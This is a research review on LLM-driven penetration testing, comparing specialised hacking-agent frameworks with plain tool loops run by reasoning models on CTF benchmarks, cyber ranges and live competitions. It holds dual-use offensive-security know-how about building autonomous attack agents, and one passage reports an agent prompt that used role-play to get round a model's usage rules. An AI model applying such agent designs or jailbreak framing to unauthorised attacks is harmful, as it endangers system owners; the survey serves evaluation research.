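# Do reasoning models make specialised hacking-agent frameworks obsolete?

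## Frameworks, reasoning models and the claim that one replaces the other

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, in which security professionals look for exploitable weaknesses before a hostile attacker finds them. *PENTESTGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into five phases: reconnaissance (learning what the target consists of), scanning for machines and services that respond, vulnerability assessment, exploitation, and post-exploitation (what the tester does once inside, including the report). Testers alternate between surveying everything the target exposes and investigating one promising weakness in depth, and much of the skill is in judging when to abandon a path.

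Since 2023 researchers have tried to automate this work with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, counted two papers on the subject from 2023 and 37 from 2025. In the earliest systems the model only gave advice, and a person typed the commands and copied the results back. In a hacking agent, software replaces that person by passing the model's commands to a computer and returning the output to the model. Many research groups built elaborate versions of this software, with separate components for planning, acting and remembering. Newer models, trained to reason at length, now do much of the same work with very little software around them, and the dispute is over whether the elaborate versions still add anything.

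Most of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable practice target and retrieves a secret string, the flag. Scoring only requires checking whether the agent produced the string. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that works in turns. In each turn, the model receives the task and the history so far, writes a short thought about what to try, and names a command. The computer runs the command and adds its output to the history for the next turn. In one run, the agent made several attempts with a program that lists the files in a disk image, found the right entry, and used a companion program to print that file, which contained the flag.

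### Scaffolds, and what a fair comparison holds fixed

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold, or harness, is all the software that turns it into an agent: the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the control flow that determines what happens next. A specialised framework is a scaffold built for hacking, with its own planner, agent roles, memory, search procedure or attack tools. PentestGPT, an early example, split the job among three modules because its designers had found that models of the GPT-4 generation handled single steps well but lost track of the test as a whole. The simplest scaffold is a plain tool loop, in which one model issues a command, reads the output and repeats.

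A general coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is made for programmers but also suits hacking. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) point out that much of web hacking is ordinary programming. Short scripts can send requests to a site, try variations in a loop and search the replies for a pattern, and their variables can hold information that a framework would keep in a memory module.

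But a coding agent is a scaffold too, with its maker's prompt, tools for running commands and editing files, and conventions about when to stop. Dhakal and colleagues ran three coding agents on the same model and got considerably different scores, so the software around the model affected the results. Even the "plain" agents of Turtayev and colleagues had security tools, and in the best version a stronger model did the planning. The comparison in this debate is therefore between scaffolds with security-specific machinery and scaffolds without it, rather than between a framework and a bare model.

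That comparison can easily mislead, because the team that publishes a new framework often runs it on a newer model than its predecessors used. A higher score may then come from the framework, the model, the prompt, a larger budget or a different selection of tasks. Dhakal and colleagues propose a correction called the architecture residual, which is the framework's score minus the score of a plain agent using the same model. If a framework solves 80% of the tasks and a plain agent with the same model solves 70%, the residual is ten percentage points. A weak plain agent makes any framework look useful. The residual also includes the effect of any difference in budget or test conditions between the laboratories that ran the two systems.

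The number of attempts matters just as much, because agents behave differently from run to run, even with identical settings. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If an agent has probability p of solving a task and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 50% chance on one attempt becomes 75% over two. One of the coding agents that Dhakal and colleagues tested solved 70 of 104 tasks in each of two passes. It solved 59 tasks in both passes and 81 in at least one.

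A comparison of one attempt by a framework with five by a plain agent therefore reflects differences in budget as well as design. Some papers instead report the best of three complete runs, which gives a score between the average for a single run and the total counting every task solved in any of the three. The right measure depends on the use. Pass@k is informative when attempts are cheap and nobody is watching the target, while pass@1 is closer to the situation of an attacker whom a defender might notice.

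### How reasoning models differ from the GPT-4 generation

Models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o begin their answer immediately. To get anything like deliberation from them, engineers had to ask for it in the prompt or build a scaffold that called the model repeatedly to plan, act and criticise the result. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 was an early example in 2024, are trained to work through a problem themselves before they answer or act, mainly by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed). Liu's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a Stanford lecture by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, describes the result as more computation per problem, which the model uses for internal chains of thought, search and checking. Brown's own slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), present this as a new dimension of scaling, in which computation is increased when the model is used as well as during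 training.

Longer thinking helps with some tasks more than others. In a 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that if a model without web access hasn't learned a person's date of birth, for example, thinking will at most improve its guess. The nearest equivalent in hacking is probably the exact syntax of an obscure tool, although an agent with a command line can at least consult the manual or try something and read the error.

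Many recent models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns extended reasoning on or off. Comparing the two settings with the same framework and tasks seems an ideal way to measure how much extra deliberation at each step affects performance. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for part of their study, *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, because all three have this setting.

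Comparing the same model with thinking on and off does not show what reasoning models have changed since GPT-4. With thinking off, a 2025 model still has whatever it learned in training about using tools, following long instructions and recovering from errors, so reasoning training could have a very large effect even if the gap between the modes is small. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 could instead overstate the effect of reasoning, because background knowledge and the amount of text the model can take in also changed. Thinking mode also uses more computation, which accounts for part of any gain, and a single score does not separate out that part.

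### Three positions

The most sweeping view is that scaffolds are temporary. Brown told Latent Space that "the ideal harness is no harness". He said that before reasoning models, engineers put a great deal of work into systems that called GPT-4o many times to get reasoning behaviour, and that reasoning models then made that complexity unnecessary and in many ways harmful. He expected the same to happen to scaffolds built on top of reasoning models. Brown was talking about agents in general, with a model playing Pokémon as the running example. He still thought a scaffold was worth having if it improved a product today, and he had no objection to giving a model tools, such as one that checks whether a move in a game is legal.

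Turtayev and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, hold a version of this view specific to hacking. Using well-known prompting methods and repeated attempts, they outscored EnIGMA, a framework with special interactive tools, and concluded that strong performance did not require advanced harnessing. This is weaker support for Brown than it first appears, because GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, chose the actions in their best agent, and o1-preview only wrote the plan. They showed that a simple scaffold was enough for easy tasks.

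Deng and colleagues (2026) take an intermediate position. They argue that most frameworks compensated for temporary weaknesses in 2023 models. Summarisers made up for short input limits, separate agent roles for poor instruction-following, and document retrieval for a lack of knowledge about security tools. These parts lose their value as models improve. Other difficulties, they argue, will outlast any particular model because they come from the structure of the task. These are planning over ten or more steps, deciding when to stop exploring and commit, storing facts more reliably than in a lengthening conversation, and judging how hard a path is while still on it. They built a new version of PentestGPT around these four difficulties, so their classification is also an argument for their own system. Later models could still show that the classification is wrong.

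A third view is that the scaffold matters at least as much as the model. Its best-known source is SWE-agent, a 2024 programming agent by John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and others. According to Dhakal and colleagues, that work found that the design of the interface between agent and computer was a main factor in performance and often mattered more than the model's raw ability. In security, Turtayev and colleagues report that better agent design in Project Naptime, from Google's Project Zero, raised scores on one of Meta's tests of memory-corruption bugs from 24% to 76%.

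Some of this disagreement is over what counts as a scaffold. A clean interface, sensible tools and enough turns are all part of one, and neither Brown nor the Palisade team objects to them. Brown would also agree with Deng and colleagues, in the 2026 PentestGPT paper, that summarisers and role-splitting were stopgaps. They disagree about whether a model can manage a long attack within its own context, without an outside structure to hold the plan. If Brown is right, the architecture residual should shrink with every model generation, on both short and long attacks. If Deng and colleagues are right, it should shrink on short tasks but persist where many steps depend on one another. The SWE-agent view implies that changing only the scaffold should move scores about as much as changing only the model.

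### The test beds

Distinguishing between these predictions requires tasks of different lengths. The usual test beds differ in length, but their lengths are counted in turns, steps or sub-tasks, which are not interchangeable.

| Test bed | Contents | What counts as success | Length of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 100 small challenges at high-school level | The flag | Often one or two turns |
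| XBOW benchmark | 104 web applications covering 26 kinds of vulnerability | The flag | Typically 1–3 steps |
| PentestGPT benchmark | 13 practice machines, easy to hard | Full control of a machine, or a share of 182 sub-tasks | 9–22 sub-tasks per machine |
| GOAD | A Windows network of five machines | Number of machines compromised | 5–10 chained steps |
| Cyber ranges | Simulated networks of varying size | Stages reached, or the whole attack | Varies, often long |

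*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) took its CTF tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform for students. Each task consists of an instruction, some files and a hidden flag, inside a disposable Linux environment. Yang and colleagues expected the tasks to require multi-step plans and a change of strategy when a plan failed, but by late 2024 Turtayev and colleagues' agent finished many of them in a turn or two, and an elaborate tree search added little. InterCode-CTF can therefore show that an agent is competent at a command line, but it shows almost nothing about planning. Scores from different papers are also based on different task lists, since Turtayev's team at Palisade dropped 15 tasks, most of which relied on unavailable internet resources, and a Google DeepMind team used only 81.

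The XBOW benchmark comes from XBOW, a company that develops AI for security testing. According to *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024), the company gave several penetration-testing firms a list of vulnerability classes and let them design the challenges, so that none could have been in a model's training data. That was no longer guaranteed once XBOW published the set in November 2024, although the files carry a marker string that lets model developers filter them out. Dhakal and colleagues plant a new random flag for every run, so a memorised flag is useless, but a model could still have learned how the challenge works from its training data. They also had to repair about 40 of the targets, so different laboratories may be running slightly different versions. Because the solutions are so short, planning amounts to picking the right weakness and dropping the wrong ones early.

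High scores also limit what benchmarks can show about frameworks. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, had dismissed the public benchmarks as "totally saturated" by late 2025. Once a plain agent solves 95% of a benchmark, a framework can add at most five percentage points, however good its planner is.

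Planning matters more in the PentestGPT benchmark. In 2023, Deng and colleagues selected 13 machines from the training platforms HackTheBox and VulnHub and broke each standard solution into sub-tasks. Three certified testers then attempted the machines independently to check the breakdown. An agent has to find a way in and then work up from an ordinary account to full control, and it can waste a whole run on the wrong entry point. Sub-task results show where an agent stalled, if a study reports them, but the 2026 PentestGPT paper gives its main results by whole machine. With only 13 machines, each one moves the score by almost eight points. Public walkthroughs of the machines also exist.

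GOAD (Game of Active Directory) is a practice network from the security company Orange Cyberdefense. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. OWASP's directory entry *Game of Active Directory* lists five virtual machines in three domains, which are separately administered groups of accounts and computers. A password from one machine may open another much later in the attack, so an agent that loses track of its findings gets stuck. This makes GOAD a much better test of memory and planning than any single web application, and Deng and colleagues consider it the closest of current benchmarks to a real company network. However, its scoring is coarse. Each machine counts for 20 percentage points, and a single lucky run can produce a difference that large.

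GOAD is a small example of a cyber range, a simulated network on which an agent can attempt a whole attack from first foothold to final objective. Evaluators can make a range as long and branching as they like, so ranges are a natural place to test whether outside planning has lasting value. Most ranges, however, have no active defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding them, partly because ranges of passive machines may soon saturate, as CTF challenges have begun to. A clumsy sequence of guesses takes only time and computation on a passive network but could end the attack on a defended one, so a planner that avoids wasted moves might be worth more than tests on passive ranges suggest.

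## How the planner-executor and multi-agent frameworks of 2023 and 2024 work

Before building PentestGPT in 2023, Deng and colleagues tested language models with almost no supporting software on their 13 practice machines. A human tester typed in whatever the model proposed, even when it was plainly wrong, and pasted the result back into the chat. GPT-4 completed five machines and 95 of the 182 sub-tasks, while GPT-3.5 completed one machine and 42 sub-tasks.

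The most common cause of failure, in 74 of 195 trials, was losing track of earlier findings. Every model has a limit on the text it can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or parts of words), and a single security tool can print thousands of them. The models also gave more weight to recent text, so they pursued one service on the target exhaustively and neglected the others. In 55 trials they produced faulty commands, often using the right tool with a made-up setting. Deng and colleagues considered using a model with a larger limit, but they expected it to favour recent text as well.

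### PentestGPT's three modules and its human operator

PentestGPT copies the division of labour in a testing team, where a lead tester keeps the overview and junior testers handle single tasks. Each of its three modules is a separate conversation with a language model, with its own instructions and history. One round goes like this:

1. The reasoning module keeps a task tree, an indented outline of the whole test in ordinary language. Each entry is a task with its status (done, failed, under way or still to do) and any finding. The module lists the open tasks, estimates which is most likely to lead to a break-in, and passes that one on.
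2. The generation module opens a new conversation for this task alone. It expands the task into smaller steps and then turns each step into an exact command, or into instructions for a program with windows and buttons.
3. The human operator carries out the instructions and returns the result, labelled as tool output, a web page or source code.
4. The parsing module shortens the result to what matters for the test.
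5. The reasoning module updates the tree. A check then confirms that only entries at the ends of branches have changed, and the model has to redo the update if it altered anything higher up.

The tree keeps earlier findings available to the model when it chooses its next task. On one practice machine, a file-transfer service accepted uploads, a website displayed the same files, and breaking in required using both. A plain GPT model found the upload but never connected it to the website. PentestGPT switched between the two services and identified that the files matched.

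The operator's contribution is hard to estimate. In the first trials, testers were told to follow the model literally, but they used their own expertise to operate graphical programs and corrected commands written for a different version of a tool. In everyday use, the operator can also question the reasoning module and edit the tree. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) cites a demonstration in which PentestGPT's author worked out without the system's help that a firewall was making a tool fail.

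With GPT-4, PentestGPT completed eight of the 13 machines, three more than plain GPT-4. Deng and colleagues also report that it completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 and 228.6% more than GPT-3.5, but the second figure seems to compare different models. GPT-3.5 completed 42 sub-tasks, and 228.6% more than that is 138. The GPT-3.5 version of PentestGPT completed only two easy machines, so it is very unlikely to have completed 138 sub-tasks, and that total almost certainly belongs to the GPT-4 version. Only the 58.6% figure, then, compares PentestGPT with the same model used alone. Even that may be a little high, since 138 is only 45% more than the 95 sub-tasks that plain GPT-4 completed in the first trials.

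Deng and colleagues then removed one module at a time. Performance dropped only slightly without the parsing module, because the version of GPT-4 they used could take in 32,000 tokens, enough for most tool output. Without the generation module, the system did slightly better than plain GPT-4. Without the reasoning module and its tree, it completed only 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version, and fewer than plain GPT-4, because the generation module's long instructions cluttered the conversation. The gain therefore depended on using the reasoning and generation modules together.

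PentestGPT also attempted ten machines that were live challenges on HackTheBox at the time, five times each. It completed five of them at least once (a pass@5 of 50%), and 17 of the 50 attempts succeeded (a pass@1 of 34%). Plain GPT-4 did not attempt these machines.

### A planner, a manager and six specialists

The next step was to have an agent work without a human. According to *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), a single GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given the published description of each one, but only 7% without it. It could carry out an attack but rarely work out which one to try. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) attribute this to web pages quickly filling the agent's history, and to the agent having trouble going back to try another kind of flaw once it had started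 on one.

Their system divides the work among three levels. A planner explores the website and decides which pages and kinds of weakness to focus on. A team manager chooses which specialist agent to send, reads the record of earlier runs, and can send the same specialist again with more detailed instructions. The manager also decides when to change approach, so the specialists don't have to. The third level has six specialists, of which four each handle one class of web flaw, one operates a vulnerability scanner, and one is a generalist. Each specialist has a tailored prompt and five or six documents that the designers collected from the web.

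One recorded example shows how this helps. On a content-management system, the first specialist only logged in on its first run, reached the administration area on its second, and found a flaw on its third. After a second specialist failed, the manager used what the first had learned and sent a third straight to the administration area, where it found another flaw on its first run.

Zhu and colleagues tested the team on 14 flaws in open-source web software, all published after their GPT-4 model's training cutoff. The agents received no descriptions of the flaws. The team's pass@5 was 42%, twice that of a single GPT-4 agent, or about six flaws against three. Its pass@1 was 18%, 4.3 times the single agent's, but this comparison favours the team because one attempt could include several runs by each specialist, as in the example above. A run by the team cost $4.39 on average, against $3.52 for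 the single agent in the earlier study with descriptions.

Replacing the specialists with one generic agent cut pass@1 by a factor of 2.1, and so did removing the documents. Calling specialists at random, without the planner and manager, cut it by a factor of 13. If each flaw had five runs, that is about one success in 70 runs. Random choice is a weak baseline because it keeps sending the wrong specialist. A better test would compare the hierarchy with a single agent that has all the same documents and can choose for itself, but Zhu and colleagues did not include such an agent.

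### State machines, retrieval and phases

Other teams divided the work differently. In *AutoPT*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) saw that agents kept tinkering with one failing attack when even a junior tester would have moved on after a try or two, so they had ordinary code decide when to move on. AutoPT is a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and follows set rules for moving between them. Its states are scanning the target, selecting a weakness, reading about it, trying to exploit it, and checking the result. A language model does the scanning, reading and exploiting, while code does the selecting and checking. After a set number of failures, the code moves to the next weakness on the list.

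On 20 web targets with GPT-4o mini, AutoPT raised the completion rate from 22% for a plain agent loop to 41%, although Wu and colleagues give 36% for the same set-up elsewhere in the paper. It also cost less than a third as much. Part of the gain may come from AutoPT's checking state, which searches the output for a string that appears only after a successful attack. The designers had entered this string for each target in advance, but real targets seldom come with one. The plain agent had to judge when to stop, and giving up early contributed to 63% of its failures.

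Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *PentestAgent* that the main weakness was the model's limited knowledge. When they asked GPT-4 how to test a particular version of a server program, it gave general advice such as looking up known flaws. PentestAgent therefore has a search agent that looks online for weaknesses in the target's software, then for ways to exploit them, and stores summaries in a database. The planning and execution agents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a store of documents and adds them to the model's prompt.

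PentestAgent succeeded on 74.2% of its tasks with GPT-4 and 60.6% with GPT-3.5. The fairly small gap suggests that the retrieved material made up for some of what the weaker model didn't know, although GPT-3.5 solved none of the hard targets. It is unclear how much retrieval helped, because Shen and colleagues did not test the models in a plain loop for comparison. They compared PentestAgent only with PentestGPT, which two students operated by hand, so part of the reported time savings comes from automating the students' work.

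*VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) stands out for splitting the test into three phases with a written hand-over between them. Separate agents handle reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation, each with its own tools. The plan is a graph in which a task can start only after the tasks it depends on are complete. At the end of a phase, a summariser writes up the important findings for the next agent.

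With Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, VulnBot solved ten of 33 tasks, while the plain model solved three. These figures evidently count a task as solved if any of five runs succeeded, because VulnBot succeeded in only 19 of its 165 runs (about 12%) and the plain model in seven (about 4%). VulnBot was well ahead on both measures but far from reliable.

D-CIPHER (Udeshi and others, 2025) passes information both ways between its planning and executing agents. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of specialised agents for CTF challenges. The system plans the work, delegates it to executing agents and uses their results in further planning. With newer models, this system solved between 8% and 76% of 50 challenges, depending on the model.

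Two of these teams also built automated versions of PentestGPT to compare with their own systems, and both versions did worse than a plain model. With Llama 3.1 405B, Kong and colleagues' version completed 17% of sub-tasks over five runs, against 25% for the plain model. When Wu and colleagues added the task tree to a plain loop running GPT-4o, the number of failed runs rose from 86 to 96. The agent gave up early less often, but faulty commands contributed to 66% of failures, up from 19%. The tree apparently kept the agent going without improving its commands. These versions may be poor reconstructions, since rival teams built them, but the results agree with Deng and colleagues' finding that the tree achieved little without the rest of the system, which included a human expert.

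### The weakness behind each component

Nearly every component in these systems addresses one of four weaknesses in the model: it can take in only a limited amount of text at once (a short context), it follows instructions poorly, it knows little about tools and attacks, and it loses track of the overall goal.

| Framework | Component | Model weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | Reasoning module with task tree | Loss of the overall goal; short context |
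| PentestGPT | Generation module | Thin tool knowledge, seen in faulty commands |
| PentestGPT | Parsing module | Short context |
| PentestGPT | Human operator | No means of acting on a computer; unreliable output |
| Zero-day team | Planner and team manager | Loss of the overall goal; difficulty in changing approach |
| Zero-day team | Specialists with documents | Thin tool knowledge; short context |
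| AutoPT | Forced moves between states | Loss of the overall goal when stuck on a detail |
| AutoPT | Only the previous state's output passed on | Short context |
| AutoPT | Selection and checking by ordinary code | Poor instruction-following |
| PentestAgent | Search agent and retrieval | Thin tool knowledge |
| PentestAgent | Database of findings about the target | Short context |
| PentestAgent | Fixed format for answers | Poor instruction-following |
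| VulnBot | Three phases with summaries | Short context |
| VulnBot | Task graph, revised after failures | Loss of the overall goal; poor error handling |
| D-CIPHER | Planner and executors with feedback | Probably loss of the overall goal |

Short context is the most common weakness in the table and the easiest for a model developer to remove. However, many of the remedies work by withholding information from part of the system.

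### Where information gets lost

Suppose an agent has to find out who maintains the billing records on a small practice network. The planner begins with the task "see what the staff website contains". The executor opens the site and collects 30,000 characters of text. A line at the foot of one page mentions that old documents have moved to a machine called Archive. A summariser instructed to note software versions and login pages reduces the text to ten lines and omits the line about Archive. The planner receives no mention of Archive, so it never creates a task for it.

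VulnBot, for example, uses a language model to pick out the key information whenever a command's output exceeds 8,000 characters. This works well if the important details can be recognised immediately, but in a penetration test the importance of a detail often becomes clear only later.

Information also gets lost between the planner and the executor. Suppose the planner has read that the staff call their billing records "ledgers", but next instructs the executor only to "search the shared folder for billing records". The executor starts with an empty history, so it searches for the wrong word and finds nothing. PentestGPT's generation module also starts each task with an empty history, because Deng and colleagues wanted to keep it focused on one thing. Its only information about earlier findings is therefore what the instruction contains.

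The executor reports "no billing records found" but doesn't mention that the server cut the search off halfway. The planner marks the task as finished, although a second try might have worked. In VulnBot, the summaries between phases carry forward findings from successful tasks, so a clue from a failed task can be lost. AutoPT restricts information further by giving each state only the target, the goal and the previous state's output. A detail from the first scan therefore reaches a later state only if every state in between repeats it.

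In a plain loop, the line about Archive stays in the history, and the model can return to it much later, but everything else stays too, including pages of useless output. GPT-3.5 could take in only about 16,000 tokens, so designers had little choice but to cut the history. By 2024 several models could take in 128,000, but the problem remained. Kong and colleagues attributed 86 of 203 failures by plain Llama models with this larger limit to lost context. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o reached its context limit in 19% of its failed runs, partly because downloaded web pages included all their styling code.

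### Adding five functions one at a time

If hand-overs lose information, better connections between components should help. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) tested this on three frameworks. They used the public release of PentestGPT and rebuilt two others from published descriptions: AutoAttacker, which automates the work after a break-in, and PenHeal, which finds weaknesses and proposes repairs. For comparison, they ran GPT-4, Claude and Gemini as single agents. The tasks came mainly from HackTheBox and Metasploitable, a deliberately vulnerable practice system, and ranged from scanning to attacks on Active Directory.

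They then gave each framework one extra function at a time and measured the change in the share of sub-tasks it completed, in percentage points.

| Added function | What it does | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Shared memory | Keeps earlier results available in every phase | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Messaging between agents | Passes one module's output to the next in a fixed structure | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
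| Context-dependent tool use | Blocks repeated or pointless commands | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Adaptive planning | Reorders goals after a failure | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Real-time monitoring | Reacts to changes on the network | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Adaptive planning helped AutoAttacker and PenHeal most, and messaging helped PentestGPT most. Monitoring added five points to every system's score because it let them score on tasks that involved intercepting traffic between two machines, a category in which they had all previously scored zero.

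For all three frameworks, the starting score and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. That would be very unlikely if each gain had been measured separately, especially since the gains from shared memory and messaging should overlap. The gains look more like each framework's failures divided among five causes. If so, they reflect how common each problem was, but they are a poor guide to how much any one function would add in practice.

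As single agents, GPT-4 completed 72.7% of sub-tasks and Claude 64.6%, both more than any of the three frameworks in its original form. Gemini completed 35.9%. The best framework with one added function, PenHeal with adaptive planning, reached 72.4%, about the same as GPT-4 alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that a single agent generally retains context better than an unmodified modular system. They attribute 22% of looping failures to missing shared state between agents, which a single agent avoids because it has one continuous history. Messaging between agents therefore partly fixes a problem caused by dividing the system into modules.

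The gap between GPT-4 and the frameworks cannot be attributed to architecture alone, because the results table does not list the model each framework used. The amount of human help also differed. The paper counts 23 human interventions for GPT-4 and only five for PenHeal, so PenHeal got its lower score with much less help. Less help cannot explain PentestGPT's score, since it needed 34 interventions and still finished more than 30 points behind GPT-4.

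## How a reasoning model hacks with only a simple tool loop

A single agent avoids hand-overs, but it has no planner to suggest the next task or manager to tell it when to give up. In a plain tool loop, the software only relays commands and results and ends the run when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit, so the model makes all other decisions.

### One pass through the loop

The table shows how a plain agent works through the earlier task of finding out who maintains the billing records on a small practice network, and lists the framework component that would otherwise handle each step.

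| Step | What happens in the plain loop | Component it would replace |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The software sends the model the task, a list of tools, and every earlier command with its output. | Memory module or database of findings |
| Reasoning | The model writes out what it knows and what is still open, and decides to start with the staff website. | PentestGPT's task tree; the zero-day team's planner |
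| Action | The model writes a command that opens the site, or a short script if the job has several parts. | PentestGPT's generation module; specialist agents |
| Reading | The text of the site joins the history, and the model notices the line about a machine called Archive. | Parser or summariser |
| Revision | A search of Archive finds nothing. The model sees that the server cut the search off halfway and that the staff write "ledgers", so it searches again with that word. | AutoPT's forced moves; the zero-day team's manager |

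The model's only memory between turns is the text it receives, so it can follow an earlier plan only if that text includes the plan. Some systems discard the model's private reasoning after each turn. The model then has to write its plan in a visible message or a notes file, or work it out again.

A plain loop can lose information too. In Turtayev and colleagues' first version, the model received only its last five commands, with each output cut to 500 characters. A line at the end of a 30,000-character page would probably have been lost. They later kept the whole history and raised the limit to 3,500 characters, which might still have cut off the line. But the original page is still available, and a model that detects the cut can retrieve the rest or search the page for a particular word.

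The same model now makes the plan, carries it out and judges the result, so no other model checks its work. If it wrongly concludes early on that Archive is unreachable, that conclusion stays in the history and may make it less likely to try again.

### What reinforcement learning could teach

Reasoning models could have learned to plan and recover from errors because software can score many tasks automatically. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a flag is right or wrong. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and each attempt earns a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then shifts the model's parameters in the direction

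(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the history at turn t, aₜ is what the model wrote at that turn (including its reasoning), and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability it gave to writing aₜ. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in parameters that raises this probability fastest, and b is the average reward across attempts. Training makes everything the model wrote more likely after a success, when R − b is positive, and less likely after a failure, so nobody has to mark individual plans as good or bad.

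Suppose a model's first idea works in 30 of 100 attempts. In 35 of the other 70, it keeps repeating the idea and always fails. In the remaining 35, it notices the failure and tries something else, which works about ten times. Once the first idea has failed, only attempts that change course earn a reward, so training favours changing course over repeating, whereas AutoPT needed that rule written in code.

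This kind of training is much weaker on long tasks. If an attack has ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of completing each, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. When every attempt in a batch fails, R equals b and the model learns nothing from it. Developers can start with shorter tasks or reward intermediate steps, but the difficulty gives some support to Deng and colleagues' view that planning over many steps will remain a problem longer than the others. The checker also gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound plan.

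It is uncertain how far this explains the hacking skill of current models, since their developers publish little about training. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train that model for its security skills, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible, because debugging and hacking both involve running something, reading the error and revising. But they report no experiment that separates these causes.

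### Palisade's 95% and the models behind it

In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade reported that their plain agent had solved 95% of InterCode-CTF (81 of 85 tasks). Earlier reported scores were 29% (24 of 81) for a Google DeepMind team and 72% (72 of 100) for the EnIGMA framework. If the 15 tasks that Palisade dropped all counted as failures, its score would be 81%, still ahead of EnIGMA. Palisade also counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

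Turtayev and colleagues then changed one part of the agent at a time, including the single planning step by o1-preview.

| Version of the agent, five attempts per task | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| Full version, with a plan from o1-preview | 81 |
| Plan from GPT-4o instead | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No extra security tools or code packages | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No enforced format for the model's answers | 73 |
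| GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and commands | 71 |

Without any reasoning model, the agent still solved 78 tasks, or 92%. It solved two more tasks with a plan from o1-preview than with one from GPT-4o, a difference that could easily be chance. Enforcing an answer format, which ensures that commands and flags arrive in a usable form, added eight tasks. Palisade's headline result therefore mostly reflects good basic engineering and repeated attempts.

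An earlier part of the same study, in which each model ran alone in the first, very restricted loop, provides better evidence for reasoning models. With one attempt per task, o1-preview solved 49 tasks, GPT-4 solved 40 and GPT-4o solved 26. With ten attempts per task, GPT-4o solved 43. After the loop was improved, GPT-4o solved 78 with five attempts per task, so on these easy tasks the design of the loop mattered more than the choice of model.

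Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although most were simple enough to guess. In another case, the agent used a web address from a different challenge, which it had not seen during the run.

### An early failure of o1 in a fixed agent

Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPenBench*, got a very different result with o1. At every step, their agent calls the model three times, to summarise the history, write a thought and choose a command. The summary is meant to keep distracting text out of the later calls. They separated the thought from the command because the command did not always follow from the thought when the model produced both at once.

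In a test to choose the model for the main experiments, six candidates each made five attempts at one simple task that takes at least eight commands. GPT-4o succeeded every time and GPT-4 Turbo twice. Both o1-preview and o1-mini failed all five runs.

The failure of o1-preview is very weak evidence about how well it plans. The agent's instructions included a role-play intended to get round a model's usage rules, and Gioacchini and colleagues attribute the failure to o1-preview's resistance to such tricks. The smaller o1-mini didn't have that problem, but it lost track of its situation and completed only 27.5% of the intermediate steps. Gioacchini and colleagues also left in the prompts' instruction to think step by step, which OpenAI considered unnecessary for o1.

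In Palisade's plain loop, o1-preview had been the best of the three models. The prompts, tasks and safeguards all differed, so the contrast proves little on its own, but it does suggest that prompts written for one kind of model can make another perform worse. If a GPT-4-era framework does badly with a reasoning model, unrevised prompts may be part of the reason.

### GPT-5 in live competitions

By late 2025 Palisade was running much harder tests with even less software. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in three live competitions with new challenges that could not have been in its training data. They either pasted each challenge into ChatGPT, with a prompt of a few sentences, or used Codex. When ChatGPT's solution was wrong, a person showed it the error message and it corrected the mistake.

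GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 teams in ASIS CTF, one of the year's most highly rated events, 49th of 474 in CorCTF and 43rd of 518 in snakeCTF. One of the ASIS challenges was to recover a secret key from 19 signed messages and the source code of the signing program. Only 32 teams solved it, in a median time of almost six hours. GPT-5 Pro solved it in 35 minutes with two requests, though the fastest human team took 25 minutes.

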